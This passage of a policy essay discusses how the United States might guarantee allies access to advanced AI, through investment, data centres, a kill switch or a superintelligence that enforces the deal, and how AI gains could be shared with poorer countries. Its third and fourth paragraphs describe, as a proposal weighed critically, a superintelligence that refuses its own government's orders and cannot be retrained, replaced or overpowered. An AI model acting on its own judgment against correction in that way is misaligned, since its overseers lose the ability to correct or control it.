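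The company might not be able to keep its promise. Suppose Japan invests $50 billion in return for permanent access, and the US government later bans exports of the best models. The company would have to obey American law. Japan would still own its shares, which might have risen a lot, so the investment would protect its income better than its access. A data centre in Japan would protect access better if the contract left a working copy of the model there, but the copy would soon be out of date.

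The plan's most drastic way to enforce a deal is a kill switch that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States cut them off. This could deter a breach as long as those data centres were essential. But using the switch wouldn't restore access and might start a war, so the United States might not believe the threat. A false alarm or a stolen password could also lead to the data centres being destroyed even if no one had broken the deal.

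In the second stage, the superintelligence itself would enforce the promise. It could help the United States become as rich as the country liked, but would refuse to attack other countries or interfere in how they govern themselves. The United States might accept this because conquering its allies isn't an important goal for it, and because in return they would cooperate and leave its data centres alone.

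However, the promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain the AI, replace it or overpower it with soldiers. That would mean permanently giving a machine a great deal of military and political power, which many Americans would find insane. Inspectors would also have to predict who would win a fight between the AI and everyone trying to change it, which is much harder than checking how a company trained it. Forethought thinks a gradual handover is more realistic, and wants middle powers to start pressing for suitable rules now, before the gap grows.

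Even if the second stage worked perfectly, it would protect countries from conquest without giving them equal economic power. Citizens of a middle power could be free and very rich while producing a tiny share of the world's output. A stronger version would also train the superintelligence to guarantee equal access to AI. That would come closer to a balance, but the United States would have to give up much more.

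### Sharing the gains with everyone else

Most countries make no advanced chips and have little to invest. Their usual way of catching up, attracting factories with cheap labour, would stop working after full automation. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists three things that leading countries could share with them: access to AI systems, part of the money made from AI, and resources such as computing power.

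Money carries the least risk of misuse, but the donor can stop paying at any time. Computers are harder to take back once they are in the recipient's country, and the recipient can use them for purposes the donor dislikes. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines redistribution with technology transfer, training and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Poor countries also need electricity as well as chips. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have none, so a free AI model would be of little use to them.

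If one country pulled far ahead, it could greatly raise other countries' incomes by giving away a small share of its own. For example, if it produced 99% of the world's output, giving away 1% of its income would nearly double everyone else's. But it could easily break a promise to share, even one that cost it so little. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and most of them have never met it.

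Self-interest may be a more reliable motive. *Options and Motivations* notes that the American government could support sharing to advance its economic and security interests. China is already competing for influence this way. The Irish Times reports that at the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India and South Africa, Xi Jinping promised to help set up a shared open-source AI community and build smart factories. Around the same time, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, but in a way that "protects the lead of the US and its allies".

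This rivalry gives poorer countries bargaining power, since each side wants their markets and diplomatic support. They would lose that power if either side won. Even now, the leaders in AI have reasons to share little. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* points out that governments treat AI as a matter of national security and that companies see poorer countries as unprofitable and legally risky.

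Google has a commercial reason to want wide access, because it can sell AI anywhere people can pay for it. The DeepMind Institute launched in September 2026, and its early essays include "The case for global benefit from AI" (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president who helps lead the institute, questioned how each country could handle safety on its own when people will use AI everywhere, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, DeepMind Launch Institute To Examine Artificial General Intelligence, Says Report*. His concern is a good reason to include other countries in safety decisions, but it doesn't oblige anyone to share the profits. Google also couldn't keep selling its best models abroad if the US government banned their export.

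Alaskans could vote against the governor who halved their dividend, but the farmer has no vote in the country that would pay hers. Her government would be in a stronger position if it had used the early payments to buy land, power stations and computers at home, because the paying country could not then end her income just by stopping a transfer.
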